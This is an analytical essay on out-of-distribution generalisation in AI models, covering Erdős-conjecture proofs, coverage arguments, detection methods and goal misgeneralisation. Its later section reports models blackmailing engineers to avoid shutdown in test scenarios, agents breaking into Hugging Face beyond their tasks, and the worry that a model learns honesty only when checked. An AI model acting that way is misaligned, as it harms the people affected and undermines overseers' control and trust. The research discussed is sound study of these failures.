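The research organisation Epoch AI used this in a test called FrontierMath Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5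 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 settled none.

One of Astra's two results concerns networks of points joined by lines, coloured so that joined points have different colours. Suppose two colours are almost enough, meaning that any part with n points can be coloured with two after removing at most f(n) lines. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole network might still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f(n) grows. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if f(n) grows slowly enough.

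Astra also made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, and across all of them it resolved five of the conjectures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test, and stresses that the five results are not a score.

Quanta Magazine reported that some of the problems that changed from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's website had been solved years earlier. This is less likely for the 68, because mathematicians have studied most of them closely for decades. Repeated attempts also suggest that Astra wasn't simply recalling a known result. It disproved the colouring conjecture six times, using what Adamczewski and Bloom first thought were three different arguments. A model reproducing a forgotten paper would probably have given the same argument each time.

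Even so, the absence of a published solution rules out only copying. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from reproducing a known proof to recombining known techniques in a way that counts as real research, and they find it hard to say where a given solution falls. A famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method that everyone had overlooked. The judges in the soft contamination study would have counted a training example as a duplicate if it supplied the insight for the test problem. By that standard, an open problem could have a semantic duplicate in a neglected paper from another field. But the main difficulty would then have been recognising that the paper was relevant, which generations of mathematicians had failed to do, so it is very hard to say whether such a problem is covered or new.

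### A complete description and no answer

The statement x of an open problem has plenty of probability under the training distribution, but the pair of x and its proof y has none. The premise that the training data cover whatever people can describe is true of x, but it doesn't help with y. The model can reach y only by combining known mathematics in a new way, so the argument depends entirely on the premise about recombination.

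A program of modest length could write out every possible Lean proof in order of size and stop at the first one that settles the conjecture. So if a proof or disproof exists, it has a fairly short description in Solomonoff's theory. But a description can determine an answer completely and still be almost useless for finding it. With 100 characters to choose from, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, and no computer could check more than a tiny fraction of them.

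Astra's two proofs are strong evidence against the view that a language model can only reproduce solutions it has seen. Its 66 failures within the budget are weaker evidence for that view. Taken literally, the strong version of the coverage argument implies that a model will solve any problem with a clear description, yet Astra failed on 66 clearly described problems. But those descriptions weren't complete by the earlier test, because no competent person had solved the problems from them. The failures confirm that the problems are hard, but don't show that they are hard because they are unlike the training data.

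Some failures may have come from the difficulty of writing a proof in Lean rather than from the mathematics. A published proof can cite a known theorem in one line, but a Lean proof may have to prove that theorem from scratch. Epoch AI notes that an 18-page argument for an earlier Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

Some conjectures that went unsolved at $300 were solved soon afterward. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from an OpenAI release that month. OpenAI had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Lean has checked many of the proofs. Claims about how little help the model needed are less certain. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted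 hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating them as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results.

The 17 solved conjectures will gradually become less useful as a test of novelty, because later models may train on the solutions. As of 29 October, every model Epoch AI had evaluated had a training cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before the first solution.

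### "Can be covered" and "is covered"

The same thing can happen to any test that people can describe. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, machine-learning researcher Shashwat Goel (shash42) argues that a description of a set of tasks is now enough to train a model for it. A developer can pay people to write examples, or use language models to transform existing data into the required form. Goel thinks this is why scores on fixed tests rise so easily. But he adds that the number of possible task descriptions grows combinatorially, that everyone wants something slightly different, and that models do not necessarily generalise to all of it.

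Goel's point separates two claims that are easy to confuse:

- **Coverable.** For every task that someone can describe, there is some training set that would prepare a model for it.
- **Covered.** There is one training set, the one the model actually had, that has prepared it for every task that someone can describe.

Even if every task has some training set that covers it, there may be no single training set that covers every task, just as every lock can have a key without one key opening them all. Rapid progress on a test after its publication is evidence for the first claim, that each task has such a training set. A coverage argument about a model in use today depends on the second, that one training set covers every task.

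An artificial example shows what could connect them. Suppose tasks vary in 8 respects, with 10 options for each, which makes 100 million kinds of task. A developer who can train for 10,000 kinds a year would need 10,000 years to train for each one separately. Suppose instead that training for one kind also prepares the model for every kind that differs from it in a single respect. Training for one kind then covers 73 kinds, and covering them all takes at least 137 years. If training carries over to kinds that differ in up to three respects, it covers 43,165 kinds, and training for about 2,300 well-chosen kinds might be enough, which would take less than three months.

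A model's coverage of the describable world therefore depends mostly on how far training on one task carries over to another. Goel is fairly optimistic that it carries over to many requests, such as coding tasks that combine familiar elements. The OMEGA results were much less encouraging, since practice on two mathematical skills usually did little to help with problems that needed both. Goel concludes that generalisation is a matter of degree, which is the weak version of the coverage argument.

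Some tasks can't be covered in advance. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give the examples of tasks that depend on events after training or on private documents. Adjusting a model's parameters can't supply a fact that is missing from the data used to adjust them. Wang, Liu and colleagues also make the broader claim that no method whose coverage is fixed at design time can handle uses that nobody could list beforehand. This follows from the definition of coverage, but it leaves open how large the coverage is. A model that had learned sufficiently general skills might handle many uses its developers never thought of.

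### Whether hidden overlap is good enough

A supporter of the coverage argument may reply that the distinction between overlap and generalisation doesn't matter in practice. Someone who needs a function to flatten a list does not care whether the model worked it out or had seen fifty like it. Developers can keep adding whatever people commonly ask for, until nearly every request resembles something in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid objection to their project and warn against reading their results as proof that progress on tests is illusory.

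For common tasks the reply is right. It fails when somebody uses a test score to predict performance on other tasks. Suppose a model solves 95 per cent of problems that have a counterpart in its training data and 40 per cent of those that don't. On a test where 76 per cent of the problems have counterparts, it scores

0.76 × 95 + 0.24 × 40 ≈ 82 per cent.

A company might use a model that solves 95 per cent of problems with counterparts in its training data and 40 per cent of those without. If only 10 per cent of the company's problems have counterparts, the model solves 0.10 × 95 + 0.90 × 40, or about 46 per cent, of them. Success that comes from overlap is as useful as generalisation only if the work overlaps with the training data as much as the test did.

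That condition is likely to fail in the cases people care about most. As Goel observes, once a model can do one set of tasks, people want to use it for another, so demand keeps moving towards tasks that the training data cover less well. A company's internal procedures may never have appeared in any public text, and researchers take up questions because nobody has answered them yet. Developers could measure how much a customer's tasks overlap with the training data and report accuracy separately for tasks with and without counterparts there. Customers usually can't do this themselves, because few companies publish their training data as Olmo's developers do.

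## Whether the label predicts failure before it happens

Customers who can't inspect the training data are still told not to rely on a model "out of distribution". This advice is useful only if someone can say beforehand which tasks are out of distribution. In an online discussion of Jeremy Howard's podcast remarks, one participant doubted that anyone can. Language models combine things that appeared separately in training but never together, and if every such combination counts as inside the distribution, it is hard to see what remains outside. Anyone can call a request out of distribution after the model fails, but the label explains the failure only if someone could have predicted it.

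The participant's rule of thumb was that models mostly fail because they lack context. The more background Claude had on a research problem, the closer its work came to matching or exceeding the participant's. This explanation may well be right, but it also needs to be tested on whether it predicts failures in advance, because after any failure one can say that the prompt must have left something out.

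How badly a model predicts a text is the obvious measure of whether the text is out of distribution. Using this measure to predict failure is not circular, because the claim that a model makes more mistakes on questions whose wording it predicts badly could turn out to be false. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute the measure from the prompt alone, but finding the mistakes requires the right answers.

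This suggests a standard for the label. Let d(x) be a score that someone computes from the input x, the model and the training data, without looking at the right answer. The label has predictive content if

P(error | d(x))

rises with d(x) on cases that played no part in designing the score. The score should also add something to simpler forecasts, such as one based on how hard the task is for people. Counts of how often people use a cipher and distance to the nearest training image have both passed versions of this test in narrow settings.

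### Why low likelihood is a poor warning

Christopher Bishop suggested in 1994 training a second model to estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution, and not trusting the classifier when that probability is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tried this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) with Glow, a model that computes an exact likelihood for any image. The table gives the average number of bits Glow needs per colour value. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

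| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | Handwritten digits: 1.833 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | House numbers: 2.389 |

In both cases the model rated the unfamiliar images as more likely than the familiar ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so the difference for a whole image averages about 3,300 bits. The whole range of scores for house numbers had shifted, so outliers did not cause the difference. A model trained on house numbers did not rate animals and vehicles as more likely. The effect also appeared in two other types of model, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text.

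Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that nobody should find this paradoxical. The likelihood of an image is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume, and a region can have a high density but so little volume that samples almost never land there. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of d dimensions. Then

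log p(x) = −(d/2) · log 2π − ‖x‖² / 2,

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The density is highest at the centre. But for d = 100 the average of ‖x‖² is 100, so a typical sample lies about 10 from the centre. A ball of radius 5 has only 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the volume of a ball of radius 10, and the chance that a sample falls inside it is less than one in ten trillion. Samples form a thin shell, like a soap bubble.

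A second source has the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.1 in each dimension. Its samples lie about 1 from the centre, where the training distribution's density is about 3 × 10²¹ times as high as on the shell. The training data contain nothing like these samples, but a likelihood test would rate them as extremely familiar. Nalisnick and colleagues explain the house numbers in a similar way, as images with roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 and less variation.

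The same thing happens with strings. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but its probability is only about 6 × 10⁻²³, and nearly all sequences actually tossed contain about 60 heads. The 1,700 transoms may be a similar case, because after a few dozen repetitions a language model will probably assign very high probability to another "transom", so the average probability per token could be higher than in an ordinary email.

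### Comparing two distributions

The remedy is to ask how much better another source would explain the input. If p_in is the training distribution and p_out the other source, the likelihood ratio is

S(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x).

For the two bell curves, S is about 3 × 10⁷⁸ at a distance of 1 from the centre and about 10⁻²⁰⁵⁰ at a distance of 10, so it separates them perfectly well. A classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other test catches more inputs from the second source at the same rate of false alarms. The ratio also gives a probability. If a share α of all inputs comes from the second source, then

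P(second source | x) = α · S(x) / (α · S(x) + 1 − α).

With α = 0.01 and S(x) = 1,000, this is about 91 per cent.

But someone has to supply p_out, and "out of distribution" then means that an input is more like that particular alternative than like the training data. Using a constant p_out, which treats every possible input as equally likely, brings back the raw likelihood and its failures.

Language models offer a better stand-in. A company that fine-tunes a model on legal documents has two models, and the original one is a reasonable approximation to text in general. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, therefore divide the probability of a text under the original model by its probability under the fine-tuned one. They measure success by the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar text gets a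 higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Some results for Llama-13B:

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film-review sentences | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Longer film reviews | 0.773 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a virtual assistant | Requests it does not cover | 0.820 | 0.915 |
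| Genuine emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.719 | 0.992 |
| Genuine text messages | Spam | 0.957 | 0.810 |

In the first row, raw likelihood ranked the texts the wrong way round almost every time. Newsgroup posts are long and the review sentences are short, and a shorter text usually has a higher probability because its probability is a product of fewer factors. In the last row, raw likelihood did better than the ratio. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so their messages don't resemble ordinary language and the original model represents them poorly. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned that model on spam, the ratio scored 0.999.

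They also tested models that answer questions in one specialist field. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, MetaMath, a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, calculated that 30 states are 60 per cent of 50. A detector might have prevented this answer, but the best ratio to use differed between models. With everyday practical questions as the unfamiliar set, a ratio of the two models' probabilities for the answer given the question scored 0.99 for MetaMath and less than 0.01 for a model specialised in law. For the law model, a ratio based on the answer alone scored 0.99. An engineer who picks the best ratio after seeing these results is again judging after the fact.

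Detectors that use a classifier's internal representation have the same difficulty. In their critique of detection methods, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Distance from the training data in the network's representation gave an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing, because training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs. In larger networks, restricting the distance to the most informative directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others.

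The likelihood ratio between an original and a fine-tuned model is good evidence that "unlike the fine-tuning data" is a measurable property of text. It can't identify text unlike the pretraining data, because the method uses the pretrained model to represent all other text. Guerin and colleagues also found with their monitors that detecting where an input comes from is a different task from predicting whether a model will get it wrong.

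### Accuracy on the line

Forecasts of accuracy over a whole test have a better record. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on an ordinary test, A_P, with its accuracy on a shifted one, A_Q. For many shifts the models fell almost exactly on a line,

Φ⁻¹(A_Q) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(A_P),

where Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, so that going from 98 to 99 counts for more than going from 50 to 51. Suppose b is 1 and a is −0.5. A model with 90 per cent on the ordinary test would then get about 78 per cent on the shifted one, and a model with 97.5 per cent would get about 93.

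A line relating models' ordinary test scores to their scores on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 fitted 1,060 models with an R² of 0.995. The R² was 0.996 for a similar replacement for ImageNet and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Old and new types of model lay on the same line, as did models with different amounts of training. So an engineer who has tested a few models on the shifted source can use another model's ordinary test score to predict how it will do there. The close fit also shows that a shift can have a stable effect across many models.

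However, each shift has its own line, and finding it still requires labelled examples from the new source. Some shifts have no useful line. In a test on tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95 per cent ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is equivalent to guessing, to 95 per cent. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the line's R² was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

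Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the correlation can even become negative, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse after the shift. Wrong labels in the training data and nuisance features, which have no bearing on the right answer, can be enough to cause this. A model may fit a wrong label by relying on such a feature, which barely reduces its accuracy until the shift gives the feature more influence. It is therefore unsafe to assume a positive correlation for a new kind of shift without checking.

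### Forecasts without the right answers

Several methods are meant to forecast accuracy on a new source without labelled examples from it. One uses the model's confidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 per cent of familiar images and gives 90 per cent of them a confidence above 0.7. If only 75 per cent of images from a new source exceed 0.7, the forecast accuracy is 75 per cent. Another measures how often different models give the same label to the new images.

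*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted data sets, using 1,444 trained models. Most of the methods ranked results well when the shift was an artificial corruption, such as noise added to an image. They generally failed on natural shifts, such as a change of style, background or camera location. Earlier studies had mostly used artificial shifts, which made the methods look more dependable than they are. All but two of the data sets contain images, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots.

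Methods of this kind cannot detect concept shift, because they use only the inputs and the models' outputs, and those stay the same when the right answers change.

### Whether success on one shifted test predicts success on another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether good performance on one shifted test carries over to others, as it should if being good out of distribution were a single ability. They used models from OPT and OLMo2, two families of open language models. They fine-tuned each model on one data set to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it repeatedly during training on new examples from that set and on seven other sets.

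Scores on any two shifted tests will tend to rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues estimated a curve f that predicts the score on a shifted test d from the ordinary score at the same moment t. What remains is

e_t(d) = score_t(d) − f_d(ordinary score_t).

If a model's ordinary score predicts 70 per cent on a shifted test and the model gets 74, the remainder is +4. The partial correlation between two shifted tests is the correlation between their remainders during training. A positive value means that when the model does better than expected on one test, it tends to do better than expected on the other.

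They found no general pattern. The same two tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations did not become stronger in larger models. The final scores are also uneven. These are for the largest model of each family after fine-tuning on 128 examples from a set called SNLI:

| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ordinary test) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
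| MNLI, with more varied kinds of text | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail, based on science questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS, built to expose superficial cues | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS, sentence pairs that share most of their words | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. OPT was far ahead on the science questions but scored at chance on PAWS, where OLMo2 did much better. Even for this one task, which model is better out of distribution depends on the test dataset.

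The study covers only one type of task and no model above 32 billion parameters, and its checks for test questions in the pretraining data were mostly inconclusive. But it gives a good reason to distrust general claims that a model "generalises well", since such claims may hold only for the shifted tests that somebody happened to choose. Miller and colleagues' lines do not contradict this, because they show how well ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy, while the partial correlations describe the variation in shifted accuracy that ordinary accuracy leaves unexplained.

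### Signs inside the network

A more direct approach is to look for signs of unfamiliarity in the network's activity as it reads a prompt. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this with sparse autoencoders in *At the Edge of Understanding*. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of separate features, some of which correspond to concepts people can recognise. It has a large number of features available, but its training penalises using many at once.

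It is hard to know what counts as unfamiliar to a large language model, so the researchers began with a small one whose training data they controlled. They trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by another model with almost no typos. The small model read text letter by letter, so a typo could not change how the text was divided into tokens. The researchers then put one typo into a growing share of the words. The number of active features rose almost linearly with that share, and was nearly 30 per cent higher when every word had a typo.

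Their combined measure, the energy score, is

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ).

Here x is the layer's activity, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and s is a typical reconstruction error. The strength of feature i is zᵢ, and pᵢ is how often that feature is active on training text. A feature that is active 1 per cent of the time gets a weight of about 4.6, while one active 30 per cent of the time gets about 0.8. The score is high when the autoencoder reconstructs the activity badly or uses rare features to reconstruct it. The average score on the same stories rose from 528 without typos to 569 when half the words had typos.

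The number of active features can be measured before the model answers, and on average it tracks how far the text departs from known training data. It is less clear whether it predicts errors. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, typos in 5 per cent of the words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent, and the number of active features grew with the number of typos. But the typos could have caused both changes separately. A stricter test would hold the share of typos fixed and check whether the model makes more errors on questions that activate more features.

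The loss also isn't proportional to the number of typos. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1 to 74.9 per cent when 5 per cent of the words had typos, and only to 68.8 per cent when 75 per cent did. The researchers could not examine that model's internal activity, but a measure that rises linearly with typos would have forecast a much smaller loss at first and a larger one later. Typos are also the text equivalent of noise added to an image, and forecasting methods work best on that kind of artificial corruption.

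Suresh and colleagues compared individual jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety training, and found that successful ones activated more features at the end of the prompt than unsuccessful ones. That difference exists before the model starts its response, but it concerns compliance with forbidden requests, not mistakes in answering ordinary ones.

Their energy score hardly correlated with two established measures of unfamiliarity on the same texts with typos in 20 per cent of the words. The coefficients were between -0.09 and 0.09. One of the two measures uses the spread of the model's predictions, and the other uses distance in its representation. All three are supposed to show how far a text is out of distribution, but they would pick out different texts. Somebody who calls a text out of distribution without naming a measure has therefore not made a definite prediction.

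### When the label is a forecast

The label "out of distribution" can help predict failure when it comes with a named source or measure and a record of how models have done on similar cases. For example, someone might forecast that a model will lose about 12 points on photographs from a new collection because other models with the same ordinary score did. The next test could refute that forecast. Saying that a request is unlike the company's fine-tuning data is a weaker forecast, because it predicts where the request came from, not whether the answer will be wrong.

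For a single prompt to a commercial chatbot, people still mostly apply the label after seeing whether the model failed. The user can't compute the likelihood ratio or the energy score, and no published result shows which of them would predict errors on ordinary requests. Anyone who called the fnurzle question out of distribution would have wrongly predicted failure, and few people would have applied the label to a puzzle about Alice's brothers before seeing the models fail.

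A customer with many similar tasks can avoid the question by checking a sample. If the model gets 80 of 100 typical tasks right, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

so its accuracy on that kind of task probably lies between 72 and 88 per cent, wherever the tasks stand in relation to the training data. This doesn't work for a month of running a company, because nobody can try a hundred such months first. Calling that task out of distribution is a reasonable warning that there is little evidence to go on, but it does not predict that the model will fail.

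## Whether a model's conduct carries over to new situations

Someone who leaves a model in charge of a company for a month needs it to be honest as well as capable. The coverage argument assumes that a model that behaves well in familiar situations will also behave well in any new situation it can handle.

### Reading about a situation and practising it

A situation can be common in pretraining text and missing from the later stages of training. A model may know a lot about how people commit fraud, for example, but whether it commits fraud itself depends largely on those later stages. Let D(s) be how often a situation s comes up in reinforcement learning, π(a | s) the probability that the model takes action a in it, and R(s, a) the reward. Training increases

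Σ D(s) · Σ π(a | s) · R(s, a),

where the outer sum runs over situations and the inner one over actions. If D(s) is zero, the situation adds nothing to the total, and training never directly corrects what the model does in it. Its conduct there comes from the pretraining text or from habits it formed in other situations.

In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute Claude's behaviour to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, while the test had the model act on its own with software tools. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories often do. If they are right, the misconduct arose partly because the pretraining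 text covered the situation well. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, misconduct was considerably more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's intended character, along with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Internet text includes many descriptions of breaking into servers, as well as statements that doing so without permission is a crime. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part and that agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside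 their assigned tasks. At least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out, according to a passage quoted on the report's LessWrong page, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*. Knowing what a break-in is therefore did not determine whether an agent took part. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, and its summary of the main findings does not attribute the incident to distribution shift. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. METR has since asked for inquiries in which outside experts can run the models and analyse their training data, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Without such access, it is hard to tell whether the agents behaved this way because the situation was unfamiliar or because training had rewarded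 similar conduct.

### The coin at the end of the level

Small experiments make the cause easier to identify, because the researchers control the training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues an aim other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example, in which the researchers trained agents to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, but in the test it was at a random place the agent could reach.

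The agent still got through the levels well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Counting coins can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will often touch it on the way. In a later replication, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* (2023), which reports the replication, suggests that this small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

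"Get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward in every training level, so more levels of the same kind could not have favoured one over the other. The curve fitted only to positive numbers had the same problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may learn the wrong one. The agent's inductive bias determines which goal it learns, and running right was apparently easier to learn than looking for a coin.

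Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from another replication, in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

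The incentive that repaired the agent's behaviour was tiny. Suppose an agent that only runs right touches a moved coin 55.5 per cent of the time, like the baseline agent. If 2 per cent of training levels have a moved coin, ignoring it costs the agent

0.02 × (1 − 0.555) ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9 per cent of its reward.

Supporters of the coverage argument can cite this result as evidence. Countless strange rules fit the altered levels, such as "take the coin in levels like these and run right in all others", but training didn't produce any of them. Once a few examples had ruled out the simplest wrong goal, the agent learned the intended one and applied it to levels it had never seen. Human writing and the later training stages vary far more than a video game does, so on this view they should rule out most wrong goals.

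A critic can reply that the levels varied widely from the start, and that this variety gave the agent robust skills but not the right goal. The repair worked because the researchers already knew which feature to vary. A chatbot trained to be honest might instead learn to be honest only when somebody can check. To separate these two goals, developers would have to train it in situations where nobody can check, but they can reward honesty only where they can find out what is true. They may be able to fake situations where nobody can check, provided the model doesn't detect that they are fake.

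I think the critic has the stronger case on the premise, because the original agent's ability carried over but its conduct did not.

 The supporter's point bears on how hard the problem is to repair.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, correcting the agent's behavior took more variation in training. The agent had to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they instead trained with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, results improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

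It can also be hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also used mazes with coloured objects, but shape usually mattered more than colour.

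Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one kind of object, or first one kind and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

If object A scores 2 and object B scores 1, the agent should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7 per cent of the other pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although they had never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training. Those preferences also depended on the whole training history. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. If language models are similar,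 the last round of safety training will not simply replace what the model learned in earlier stages. Brown and Young are more hopeful about prediction, because a simple model of the training history predicted the agents' preferences well.

### Whether competence fails along with good conduct

Unfamiliar situations would be less worrying if a model that stopped behaving well also stopped being competent. A forum post, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, calls this the "Aligned or Benign Conjecture". Under this conjecture, an agent trained towards the right aim won't act intelligently if it is too far from its training data to behave well. It might still cause accidents, but it would not work skilfully towards a bad end.

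The post takes the idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that doing something actively bad requires intelligence. A network trained by gradient descent, which adjusts its weights step by step to reduce the loss, is intelligent only because its parts did useful work in training. A part that never ran in training can't be intelligent. Harmful but competent behaviour must therefore use parts that also run on the training data, but use them under different conditions.

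One commenter accepted this reasoning about machinery but rejected the conjecture. The same machinery may keep working in a new situation without serving the same goal, or any goal related to the training objective. In CoinRun, for example, the agent used the skills it had practised to avoid obstacles on its way to the wrong place.

The post itself raises the possibility that a situation could be unfamiliar to an agent as a whole but familiar to some of its components. Its example is a soldier-like agent that defects to another army and keeps its fighting skills. Another commenter argued that good conduct and ability rely on different abstractions, which may not fail at the same time. For example, an AI bookkeeper's skill may depend on arithmetic, which works everywhere, while its honesty may depend on a habit it learned under a supervisor who read every report.

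Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure by comparing how probable an agent's path is if it is pursuing a goal with how probable the path is if the agent is following a fixed program without one. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments.

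The conjecture may still hold extremely far from the training data. For instance, the image networks whose answers drifted towards a constant were not pursuing anything. But CoinRun shows that at intermediate distances an agent can pursue the wrong aim and still be good at achieving it.

One commenter proposed avoiding that region by stopping the machine whenever its input looks unlike the training data. For example, a factory robot that opened an emergency exit and saw the sky would come to a controlled halt. Another replied that the robot might not stop for a new machine that looked much like the old ones but contained an AI, which the robot had never dealt with. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs have a mixed record, which gives this objection some support.

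### Choosing among ready-made policies

Training can also improve a language model's conduct on the tasks it includes while making it worse on others, as happened with the two formatting tags. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models in which this happens. A policy here is a rule for responding to prompts, and a conditional policy treats different kinds of prompt differently.

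In the simplest version, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 1,500 transcripts from two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt carries the label A and refuses if it carries the label B. Bob does the opposite. The questions are the same under both labels. After fine-tuning, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. They then applied reinforcement learning only to questions with label A, rewarding correct answers. After that, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B.

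They explain this as a change in the weights of a mixture,

π(y | x) = Σ wᵢ · πᵢ(y | x),

where πᵢ is one of the policies and wᵢ is the probability that the model uses it. In an idealised version, each weight depends on an underlying score, and training changes that score at the rate

wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the policy's average reward on the training tasks and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Policies that earn less than the best gradually disappear. Their conduct on tasks outside the training set does not enter the formula.

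Barzdukas and colleagues used the same construction for two kinds of shift:

- **Task coverage.** There were six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered questions under three labels and refused the rest. After reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F, the model nearly always used the policy that answers exactly those three. Accuracy was about 60 per cent on them and zero on the other three.
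- **Time.** Prompts carried a year from 2024 to 2027, and each of three policies answered questions up to its own cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Training on 2025 moved the model mostly to the 2025 cutoff, and further training on 2026 moved it to the 2026 cutoff. It never answered a question labelled 2027.

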